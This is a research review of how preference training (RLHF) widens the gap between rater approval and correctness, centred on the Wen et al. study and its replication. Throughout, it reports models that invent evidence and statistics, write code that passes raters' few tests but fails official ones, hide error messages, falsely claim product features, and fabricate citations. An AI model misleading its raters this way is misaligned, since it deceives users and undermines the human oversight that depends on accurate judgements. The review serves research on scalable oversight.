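# Extrapolating the gap between rater approval and correctness to superhuman models

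## What is being extrapolated, and why it cannot be measured directly

Preference training shapes an AI model's behaviour using judgements about which of its outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. The judgements come from a rater, usually a person with limited time but sometimes another model standing in for one. Raters approve what looks right to them, which is close to approving what is right as long as they can check the answer. When they can't, a model can earn reward for answers that look right but are wrong. Nobody has good measurements of the gap between approval and correctness for models that outperform every person who might check them, so we have to extrapolate how quickly it grows as models surpass their raters.

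### How preference training works

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the training process into three steps, which developers often repeat. Developers start with a language model that can already write fluent text. They first collect feedback on its outputs, typically by having a person read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one.

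They then fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The usual assumption is that a person's chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

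In the last step, the reward model replaces the human raters. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from its starting point.

The technique is attractive because judging a behaviour tends to be easier than demonstrating or specifying it. An early announcement, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of one person's time. It also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping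 it. Because the researchers knew what the robot was really doing, they were able to solve the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped raters judge depth.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it beside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and says preference training is used mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify. Verifiable rewards suit domains where a program can check the result, because developers can then reward correctness itself without a rater's opinion. Preference training is therefore used mostly on tasks that lack such a check.

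### Three rewards, and how they come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers actually want, such as correctness as established by several experts with no time limit or by a program's full set of tests. The human reward is an individual rater's verdict under ordinary conditions, with a few minutes and no answer key. The proxy reward is an automatic score that imitates the human verdict, usually a reward model's output. Most RLHF trains the model on the proxy reward alone, because people are too slow to score every response and experts are even slower and more expensive.

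A policy can exploit the proxy with output that a person would reject at a glance. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. A gap between human judgment and correctness is harder to deal with, because the person inspecting the output is the one who is mistaken. Wen and colleagues argue that the proxy has the same weaknesses as the raters, so a policy trained to exploit it may come to mislead people as well. They tested this hypothesis by measuring human approval before and after training.

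Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rater approval may track correctness well among answers that weren't selected for approval, but much less well after training has selected for it.

Raters can miss failures partly because they often see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically, using the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A log without errors might mean that the assistant left the system untouched, or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the message. If raters read clean logs optimistically, hiding errors earns more reward than showing them. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy whose conduct looks best given what the rater sees. When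 that policy falls short of the truly best one, it must make raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. An assistant that clutters its output with needless detail is an example of the second. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees and that the rater chooses sensibly given their beliefs, but it does not assume that the policy intends anything.

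Casper and colleagues count raters' partial view among the tractable problems, since developers can show raters more. But people judge hard examples poorly even with complete information and plenty of time, and they count this among the fundamental problems, which no version of RLHF fully solves. They add that raters' systematic errors are very difficult to model when the AI being rated is superhuman. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper about tools for raters, likewise starts from the premise that people's ability to evaluate outputs limits what RLHF can do.

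### The arithmetic of approval

A little algebra shows what "the gap" can mean. Let C be correctness, the share of a model's answers that are right. Let FN be the share of right answers that raters reject, and FP the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Approved answers are either right answers that raters accept or wrong answers that they let through, so

approval = C(1 − FN) + (1 − C)FP

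and, subtracting C, the approval-correctness gap is

gap = (1 − C)FP − C × FN

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the approval formula for language-model judges. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses the gap formula under the name "judge bias". Both formulas are simple arithmetic and also hold for human raters. The numbers below are invented.

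| Invented case | C | FN | FP | Approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Errors more convincing, correctness unchanged | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.775 | +0.275 |
| Errors equally convincing, correctness much higher | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.875 | −0.025 |

Between the first case and the second, raters become worse at catching errors and the gap nearly doubles. In the last case the gap is slightly negative, although raters still approve 65% of the errors, because the model makes few errors for them to approve and gives many right answers for them to reject by mistake. According to Lee and colleagues, raters overstate a model's accuracy when C is below FP / (FP + FN) and understate it when C is above that value, which is about 0.87 for the figures in the last row.

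The average gap and the false positive rate can therefore move in opposite directions, so a forecast that "the gap will widen" is incomplete unless it specifies which one. The average gap is useful for deciding how far to discount a reported score. Most safety concerns are closer to the false positive rate, which measures how often raters approve the model's wrong answers.

However, the false positive rate can rise even if the model becomes no more persuasive. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain are probably on harder questions, where raters would have struggled anyway. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Over a long series of improving models, few such questions might be left.

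### Three axes of extrapolation

A forecast also needs a horizontal axis. The literature offers three, and they are not interchangeable.

One is optimization pressure, or how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy produces more responses that the starting model would seldom have produced. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.2 for two responses and 5.9 for a thousand.

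Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rely on this measure, KL divergence, but warn against using it to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

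Another axis is model size, the number of parameters in the policy. It is popular partly because it is easy to count. But a larger policy is not necessarily under more optimization pressure. When Gao and colleagues trained policies of two sizes against the same reward model, the score by their better standard peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability, since a well-trained small model can outperform an older large one.

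The question about superhuman models concerns the capability gap, which is how far the model exceeds its rater on the task. The gap depends on the rater as well as the model, so replacing a student rater with a specialist shrinks it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) express the gap as a difference in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance of winning. For general ability they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses, and they concede that these ratings may partly reflect what people like. If the measure of capability is itself a tally of approval, it already contains some of the error being forecast.

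Applying evidence from one of these axes to another requires an assumption, such as that larger models exploit their raters in the same way as models trained for longer.

### The missing standard

Raters alone are enough to measure approval, but the other terms in the identity (C, FN and FP) depend on knowing which answers are right, which requires a standard better than the rater. Experts or answer keys can provide that standard while people still outperform models on a task, but most tasks have no such standard once a model surpasses every human rater.

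Even in chess, where game results prove that the best engines are stronger than any person, people cannot determine whether an individual move was right, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Their partial remedy is to look for contradictions. Mirroring a position and swapping the colours should not change its value, so an engine that assigns very different values to the two versions must be wrong about at least one. Fluri and colleagues found such cases in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine. The method gives no error rate, however, because a model can also be wrong consistently.

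Statistics offers another way out, which is to run the identity backwards:

C = (approval − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Anyone who knew the two error rates could calculate correctness from approval, but the rates depend on both the rater and the model. If an evaluator measured them in the first invented case above and applied them to the second, the formula would give a correctness of 0.75 when the true value is 0.5, and the evaluator would report a large improvement when there was none.

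In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found in real data that a judge's error rates can depend on which model it is judging. Subtracting the judge's false negative and false positive rates from 1 measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, and at zero its approval carries no information. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of two models, applying the judge's error rates on one model to both produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

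So every new model needs its own trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting the judge's judgements can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many judgements the evaluator adds. The theorem covers crowdworkers as well as AI judges.

They also show how a weak judge can reverse a ranking. In their example, the judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the key, and every model gets right whatever the judge gets right. Any other question a model answers correctly is one the judge got wrong, so the key marks the model's answer as an error and the best model ranks last.

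### What a usable estimate would need

These problems suggest two checks before extending a study's curve. First, the raters' skills, time limits and tools should stay the same throughout, because otherwise a change in the gap may only reflect a change in the raters or their working conditions. Second, the study should cover several levels of model capability, because many different curves fit two points.

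It also needs trusted answers at every level of model strength, and more of them as the models improve, because fewer of the models' answers are wrong. If a model is correct on 90% of 200 checked answers, only 20 are wrong, so an estimated false positive rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Finally, the curve should predict the gap for models that the researchers left out of the fit, preferably the strongest ones. Gao and colleagues passed a similar test in which they varied optimization pressure. They chose the formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000, which raised the KL divergence from about 6 to about 10. This was practical because they measured quality with a large reward model, which could easily score any number of outputs. A comparable test with human raters and models that increasingly outperform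 them has to use tasks on which somebody still knows better than the model, as in sandwiching experiments, where experts check the verdicts of less able raters.

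## A human study of approval before and after training, and its failed replication

In a paper at ICLR 2025, Wen and colleagues tested directly how preference training changes the gap between approval and correctness. They had people judge a model's answers before and after the training, on questions with known answers. Approval rose, correctness barely changed, and raters approved many more wrong answers. Another team then examined the code and found that, on one of the two tasks, the model rarely had enough information to answer correctly. After the team supplied that information and made some other changes, the model learned to answer correctly.

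### How the study worked

Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words). They cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

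The study used two small policies with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on example answers, then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They ran the reading experiment twice, with different reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of answers and arguments, while the "general" one learned from about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people check programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This crude reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as raters' verdicts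 correlated with each other (0.63).

The raters were better qualified than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a practice round that removed people who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Reading raters had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen, and programming raters had ten minutes and could run tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

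Each task used 250 questions, and no rater saw the same question twice. Raters used a five-step scale to report their confidence that the answer was right. Confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "Unsure" counted as a rejection.

### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
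| Change in correctness | about flat | −1.8 points | about flat |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters on the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is not very surprising, since they could read perhaps a fifth of a typical passage in the three minutes they had. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

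The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong but approved by raters plus the share that are right but rejected. The approval-correctness gap is the first share minus the second, so the change in each share can be calculated from the two measures. With the general reward, the gap widened by 11.2 points and the error rate rose by 7.4, which means that wrong answers that raters approved grew by 9.3 points as a share of all answers and right answers that they rejected shrank by 1.9. In programming, if correctness is treated as exactly flat, almost all of the change comes from incorrect programs that raters approved.

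In the task-specific run, by contrast, raters got worse in both directions under the same assumption. Approved wrong answers grew by about 11 points and rejected right answers by about 5. Because these errors partly cancel, the gap between approval and correctness widened by only 6 points while the error rate rose by nearly 16, so a forecast based on approval alone would have missed most of the increase in errors.

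Each comparison of false positive rates uses only about 100 of the 250 questions. Wen and colleagues chose 100 questions that both versions of the model answered correctly and 100 that both answered incorrectly, and only incorrect answers can be false positives. With one verdict per answer, each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The increases of 18 to 24 points are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain.

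Careless or gullible raters do not seem to explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading runs and for 90% in programming. With only 10 programmers, though, the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). Reading raters used their full three minutes both times. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

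A control run suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. On the reading task, this training did not improve the quality of the arguments, and raters often chose "unsure".

### What misled the raters

Raters explained their verdicts in writing. On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training and looked authoritative afterwards. One rater approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had invented the statistics. Real quotations taken out of context also misled raters. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one option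 and ended up with the other, which made its errors easier to notice. It did this less often after training.

In programming, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier model's program failed the rater's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

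All of this fits the reward quite closely, because a program that passes two easy tests gets the full reward, and a rater who writes a few easy tests will often approve it.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to extend the study to feedback from AI raters. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and the original code, and at first they saw the original pattern, with proxy reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released as a starting point already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

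The likely cause was that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as lacking enough, so in most cases the policy could only guess. GPT-4o could answer 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions from the full passages, so its classifications seem reasonably reliable.

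The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage, so it had little basis for scoring an answer except how good the argument sounded. Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs in an appendix table, and the passage is not among them, so Chandna and colleagues are slightly unfair to write that the paper never mentions this. But the paper does not discuss the omission, and a reader who knows that the human raters had the passage would probably assume that the reward model had it too.

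Programming had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 cannot take in text that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also wrote new prompts, which required the policy to reason before answering and described to the reward model a check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story. This time the proxy reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended at a little over 70%.

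It is less clear how far accuracy rose, because the replication reports two starting points and does not reconcile them. Its training curves go from 36% to 70%, but a note puts accuracy at 49% before reinforcement learning and 72% after it. The corresponding figures in the original study were about 52% and 50%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so a score of 36% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. The replication also reports a burst of incomplete responses early in training, when the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning. If that explains the 36%, then 49% is the fairer starting point, and the improvement is about 23 points instead of 34.

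Because the rerun changed the passages, the model and the prompts together, Chandna and colleagues added an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a setup to test its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and removed the passage from the reward model's input. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

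That is awkward for the critique as well as for the original study. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking in their simulations entirely to the missing information, but when their ablation removed that information again, the hacking did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and they did not test these separately. The quotation check may be part of the reason, since invented evidence was one of the things that had fooled raters.

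Chandna and colleagues' definition of hacking is also narrower than the finding they were checking. They looked for rising reward with falling accuracy, but the main finding of Wen and colleagues was that approval rose while accuracy did not change. A policy that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Testing whether the arguments in the ablation had become more convincing would have required showing them to people, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three experiments. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which was about all their academic budget allowed.

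### The reply, and what survives

The forum version of the critique, from December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate raters who lack the time to check a long source. They compare this with earlier debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the passage. They defend the shortened passages by saying that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The critics answer that judges in one of those debate experiments had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

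The two teams also disagree about whether the result was "unintended". Wen and colleagues had distinguished their work from studies that deliberately produce misleading models by prompting them to deceive or by using rewards designed to be exploited. They had also reported that a detector that almost perfectly spotted a deliberately sabotaged model's bad outputs did little better than guessing on their own model's. The critics think that a reward model without access to the passage pushes the policy towards bluffing so strongly that the study belongs with the deliberate ones. The original team replies that they never asked for deception or explicitly rewarded it, and that an exploitable reward does not make the result intentional. They concede that intention is a matter of degree, and now describe the work as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study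 it. This is a retreat from the original paper, which presented its training as standard practice.

For extrapolating to superhuman models, the label matters less than whether the experiment resembles a superhuman model judged by raters who lack the knowledge to judge its answers. The original team is right that a reward model without the passage resembles such a rater. But a policy without the passage does not resemble a superhuman model. The experiment mostly paired a poorly informed model, which had read about a tenth of the text during training, with hurried raters, who later had the full text but very little time to use it.

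The rerun also differs from the superhuman case, but in the opposite way. It gave the relevant facts to both the policy and the reward model, so it tested a rater who can check the answer. This is good evidence that preference training can teach correctness when the reward depends on the facts. It is little evidence about what happens when the model knows the answer and the rater has no way to find out.

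Nobody has overturned the human measurements. People approved more wrong answers after training, even though they had the passage and the policy had trained only against a reward model that lacked it. The policy's skill at sounding right carried over from the reward model to people. The failed replication weakens the programming result least, because the reward there contained some real information about correctness and the critics did not rerun that experiment.

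Even taken at face value, these results don't show how quickly the gap between approval and correctness changes. Each task used one model size and one group of raters, with one measurement before training and one after. The reading and programming results can't be treated as two points on a curve, because the tasks differ in the model, the reward, the raters and the time limit. Ratings of a few intermediate versions of the model would at least have shown whether false positives rise steadily with optimization pressure or level off.

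### Later studies

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human ratings with the repaired training. A few newer studies cover parts of the question, and two by the same group come closer to the missing case, where the model has facts the person lacks.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could read a table of product features, while its users had to ask about them. A larger language model simulated the customer and supplied the training feedback. In these simulations, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The researchers trained a second version on feedback that the simulated customer gave only after learning how the purchase had turned out, then recruited 200 people to try the two assistants.

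Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the ordinary version's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The researchers also scored each purchase from −1, for a product that failed the buyer's requirement, to 1, for the cheapest suitable one. The ordinary version averaged −0.16 and the other 0.43. Immediate approval was therefore nearly the same for a harmful adviser and a useful one. The human study took no measurements before training, so it cannot show how much of the difference RLHF created.

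*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compares what a model claims before and after RLHF, rather than what people approve. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a table showing that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted. The model claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still tell what was true but had mostly stopped reporting it. This weakens the hope that Wen and colleagues' result came only from a policy that did not know the answer. However, the models were still small, and the reward was customer satisfaction. Chandna and colleagues treat the danger of that reward as already proven and distinct from the danger of feedback by paid annotators.

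Released models also produce invented evidence. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters and found that 4.8% of citations were fabricated before post-training and 56.7% after it. A scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time. But no people rated the answers, and post-training includes much more than preference training. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since models that simply follow instructions might also invent sources when asked for them.

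However, in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), fine-tuning a model on persuasive examples increased how far it shifted people's attitudes by about 0.3 standard deviations, and a further round of preference training produced no measurable additional increase. The study concerned attitudes rather than right or wrong answers, so it is weak evidence about approval of errors, but it suggests that preference training will not make every model more persuasive.

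*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned assistants a true or a false answer to argue for, on questions that participants had initially got right half the time. Participants were right 58% of the time after the first conversation and 47% after the last. Assistants arguing for true answers were no more persuasive than those arguing for false ones, but assistants with a record of being helpful were more persuasive than those with a record of being unhelpful. If that holds for trained models, people who come to trust a model because it is usually right will also trust its mistakes, and its false positive rate could rise even if training never rewarded convincing errors.

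## People checking answers as models grow larger and newer

Wen and colleagues studied too few models to show a trend with size. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models and had people judge some of the answers. Larger models left fewer questions unanswered, but wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures, and people often accepted those wrong answers. The published results break down people's mistakes by question difficulty, not by model size, so readers have to infer any trend with size. The newest models in the study date from mid-2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Most later comparisons between model generations come from medicine, and few test whether experts catch errors.

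### Thirty-two models and five tasks

The models include ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ranging from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve from the BLOOM family, built by the open research project BigScience. Zhou and colleagues call a model "raw" if it has only learned to predict text, and "shaped-up" if its developers then trained it to follow instructions or moderated its output. Shaping is broader than preference training, since BLOOM's developers used no human feedback for it and only trained the models further on examples of many tasks. Of the study's nine matched pairs of raw and shaped-up models, only the three LLaMA 2 pairs involve RLHF, which Meta combined with other safety training.

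| Task | Questions | Feature used to estimate difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the given city is |
| Multiple-choice science, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Existing human difficulty ratings |
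| Reformatting or editing information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change needed |

Each model answered 15 phrasings of every question, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Software sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an excuse or stray text that did not answer the question.

To put the five tasks on one scale, Zhou and colleagues ran a first human study of how hard people expected the questions to be. They picked the feature of each task that best tracked these expectations, then fitted a curve that converts the feature, f, into a score from 0 to 100:

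difficulty = 100 / (1 + e^−(a + bf))

The researchers chose the constants a and b separately for each task to match people's expectations. The score estimates what percentage of people the participants would expect to fail the question. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and one graduate chemistry question scores almost 100. Many of the scores are high partly because most of the participants, who were recruited online, were not experts. The scale describes what ordinary people expect to find hard to answer, which can be quite different from what they find hard to check.

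### More answers, right and wrong

The size analysis covers the 26 models whose training compute is public. The most heavily trained used about 1,260 times as much compute as the least. Correctness rose with compute, but incorrect answers did not become rarer, and among raw models they became considerably more common. Correct and incorrect answers both replaced avoidant ones, so incorrect answers made up a growing share of failures. Zhou and colleagues measure this share as i / (a + i), where i is the share of answers that are incorrect and a the share that are avoidant. Shaped-up models avoided questions much less than raw ones and gave many more incorrect answers.

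Some of the fall in avoidance comes from models learning to answer questions rather than losing their caution, because much of the raw models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but it didn't offset the overall fall in avoidance.

The trend also has a limit. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, though it is missing from the size analysis because OpenAI has not published its compute. Once a model answers everything, any further gain in correctness has to reduce the number of wrong answers, so the curve for wrong answers from these models cannot be extended to much better ones. Developers can also change the trend deliberately. Zhou and colleagues point out that shaping had usually penalised answers that hedged, and they suggest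 training models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong.

Better models did not become predictable enough for people to know when to check their answers. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and did not clearly improve on easy ones. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% correctness even at the easiest level. Models also did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty increased, so people could not take a confident-looking answer to a hard question as a sign that the model could handle it.

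### What people let through

In the second human study, participants marked each model output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe operating region, a range of difficulty where models make few errors and people catch most of them. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check a proposed anagram solution by comparing the letters, even if they could never have solved it themselves, but they have no similarly quick way to check a claim about the largest city near a little-known town.

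Participants could recognise hard questions, and the models made more errors on them, but participants did not reject answers to them more often. This is a fairly specific kind of over-reliance, in which people had a useful warning and did not act on it.

The size of the problem is less certain. Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time, but it is unclear whether this includes all misjudgements or only wrong answers marked as correct. Zhou and colleagues describe their key measure as how often people believed an output was correct when it was not, excluding avoidant cases. That could be a share of all non-avoidant answers instead of a share of the wrong ones. If so, it is not a false positive rate, and it would be low wherever models make few errors, even if people checked answers poorly. It therefore cannot safely be compared with the false positive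 rates that Wen and colleagues measured before and after RLHF.

### From question difficulty to model size

A false positive rate can rise with model size for several reasons, of which the study best supports a change in how models fail. Suppose people never approve an avoidant answer and approve a fixed fraction f of incorrect ones. If a and i are the shares of answers that are avoidant and incorrect, people approve f × i / (a + i) of all failures. Consider two hypothetical models, a small one that is correct on 30% of questions, avoids 50% and gets 20% wrong, and a large one with 50%, 5% and 45%. If f is 0.3 for both, people approve about 9% of the small model's failures and 27% of the large one's. The rate roughly triples even though people are equally good at spotting wrong answers from both models.

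The gap between approval and correctness would not shrink either, because if incorrect answers stay as common while models improve, so do the incorrect answers that people approve. But this effect, like the fall in avoidance, ends once models answer everything.

The study gives less support to the possibility, raised earlier, that a better model's remaining errors fall on harder questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the harder questions, which would leave a larger proportion of its errors on easy ones.

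The most important question for superhuman models is whether errors on equally difficult questions become more convincing as models improve. Curves plotted against difficulty cannot answer this, because they do not separate small models' wrong answers from large models'. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, Schellaert says that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise errors. The second human study supports that as a description of ordinary users in the early 2020s, but it does not show that their supervision was getting worse.

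Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, and because the examples were chosen to show failures, they can't be used to estimate how often the models fail. The original study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, both now routine.

### Finding flaws in better summaries

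In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an older OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared people's verdicts across models of increasing ability. They trained five models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and asked people to find flaws in the summaries. One flawed summary placed a story about the video game *Minecraft* in a medieval kingdom. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best.

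Without an answer key, it is hard to say how much of this rise in approval came from better summaries. Under the approval formula, a small improvement could explain all of it, even if people got no worse at finding flaws. If people missed 15% of flawed summaries from every model and never criticised a good one, the whole increase would follow from the best model writing flawless summaries about 18% of the time and the weakest never doing so.

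But other results suggest that the flaws became harder to see. On a set of longer texts, people working alone found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries. They found flaws in 78% when a model suggested criticisms, although some of the extra criticisms may have been invalid. Saunders and colleagues also made a comparison using only summaries in which a person had already found a flaw. Models wrote helpful criticisms of these summaries less often when a more capable model had written them. This comparison excludes summaries that appeared flawless to people, so it is better evidence that the flaws were subtler.

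Saunders and colleagues trained all five models to imitate human examples, with no reward for approval. If errors do become harder to find as models improve, some of the added difficulty does not depend on preference training, and changing the reward would not remove it.

### Doctors and successive medical models

Online participants and summary labelers are not specialists, so a natural response is to use specialist raters. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, compared doctors with two generations of models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations with about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 did the grading and agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another.

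Doctors wrote some answers unaided and others by editing a model's answer. The unaided answers scored lowest. Doctors improved answers from September 2024 models, but by April 2025 their edits no longer raised the scores of answers from two newer OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

The newer models' answers still seem to have had room for improvement, since o3 scored 0.60 out of 1 on the whole benchmark, well short of meeting the criteria that doctors had helped develop. Yet doctors who were shown the newer models' answers did not improve them enough to raise the score. Criteria that a large group sets in advance may be a better standard than the judgment of any one member reading a fluent reply.

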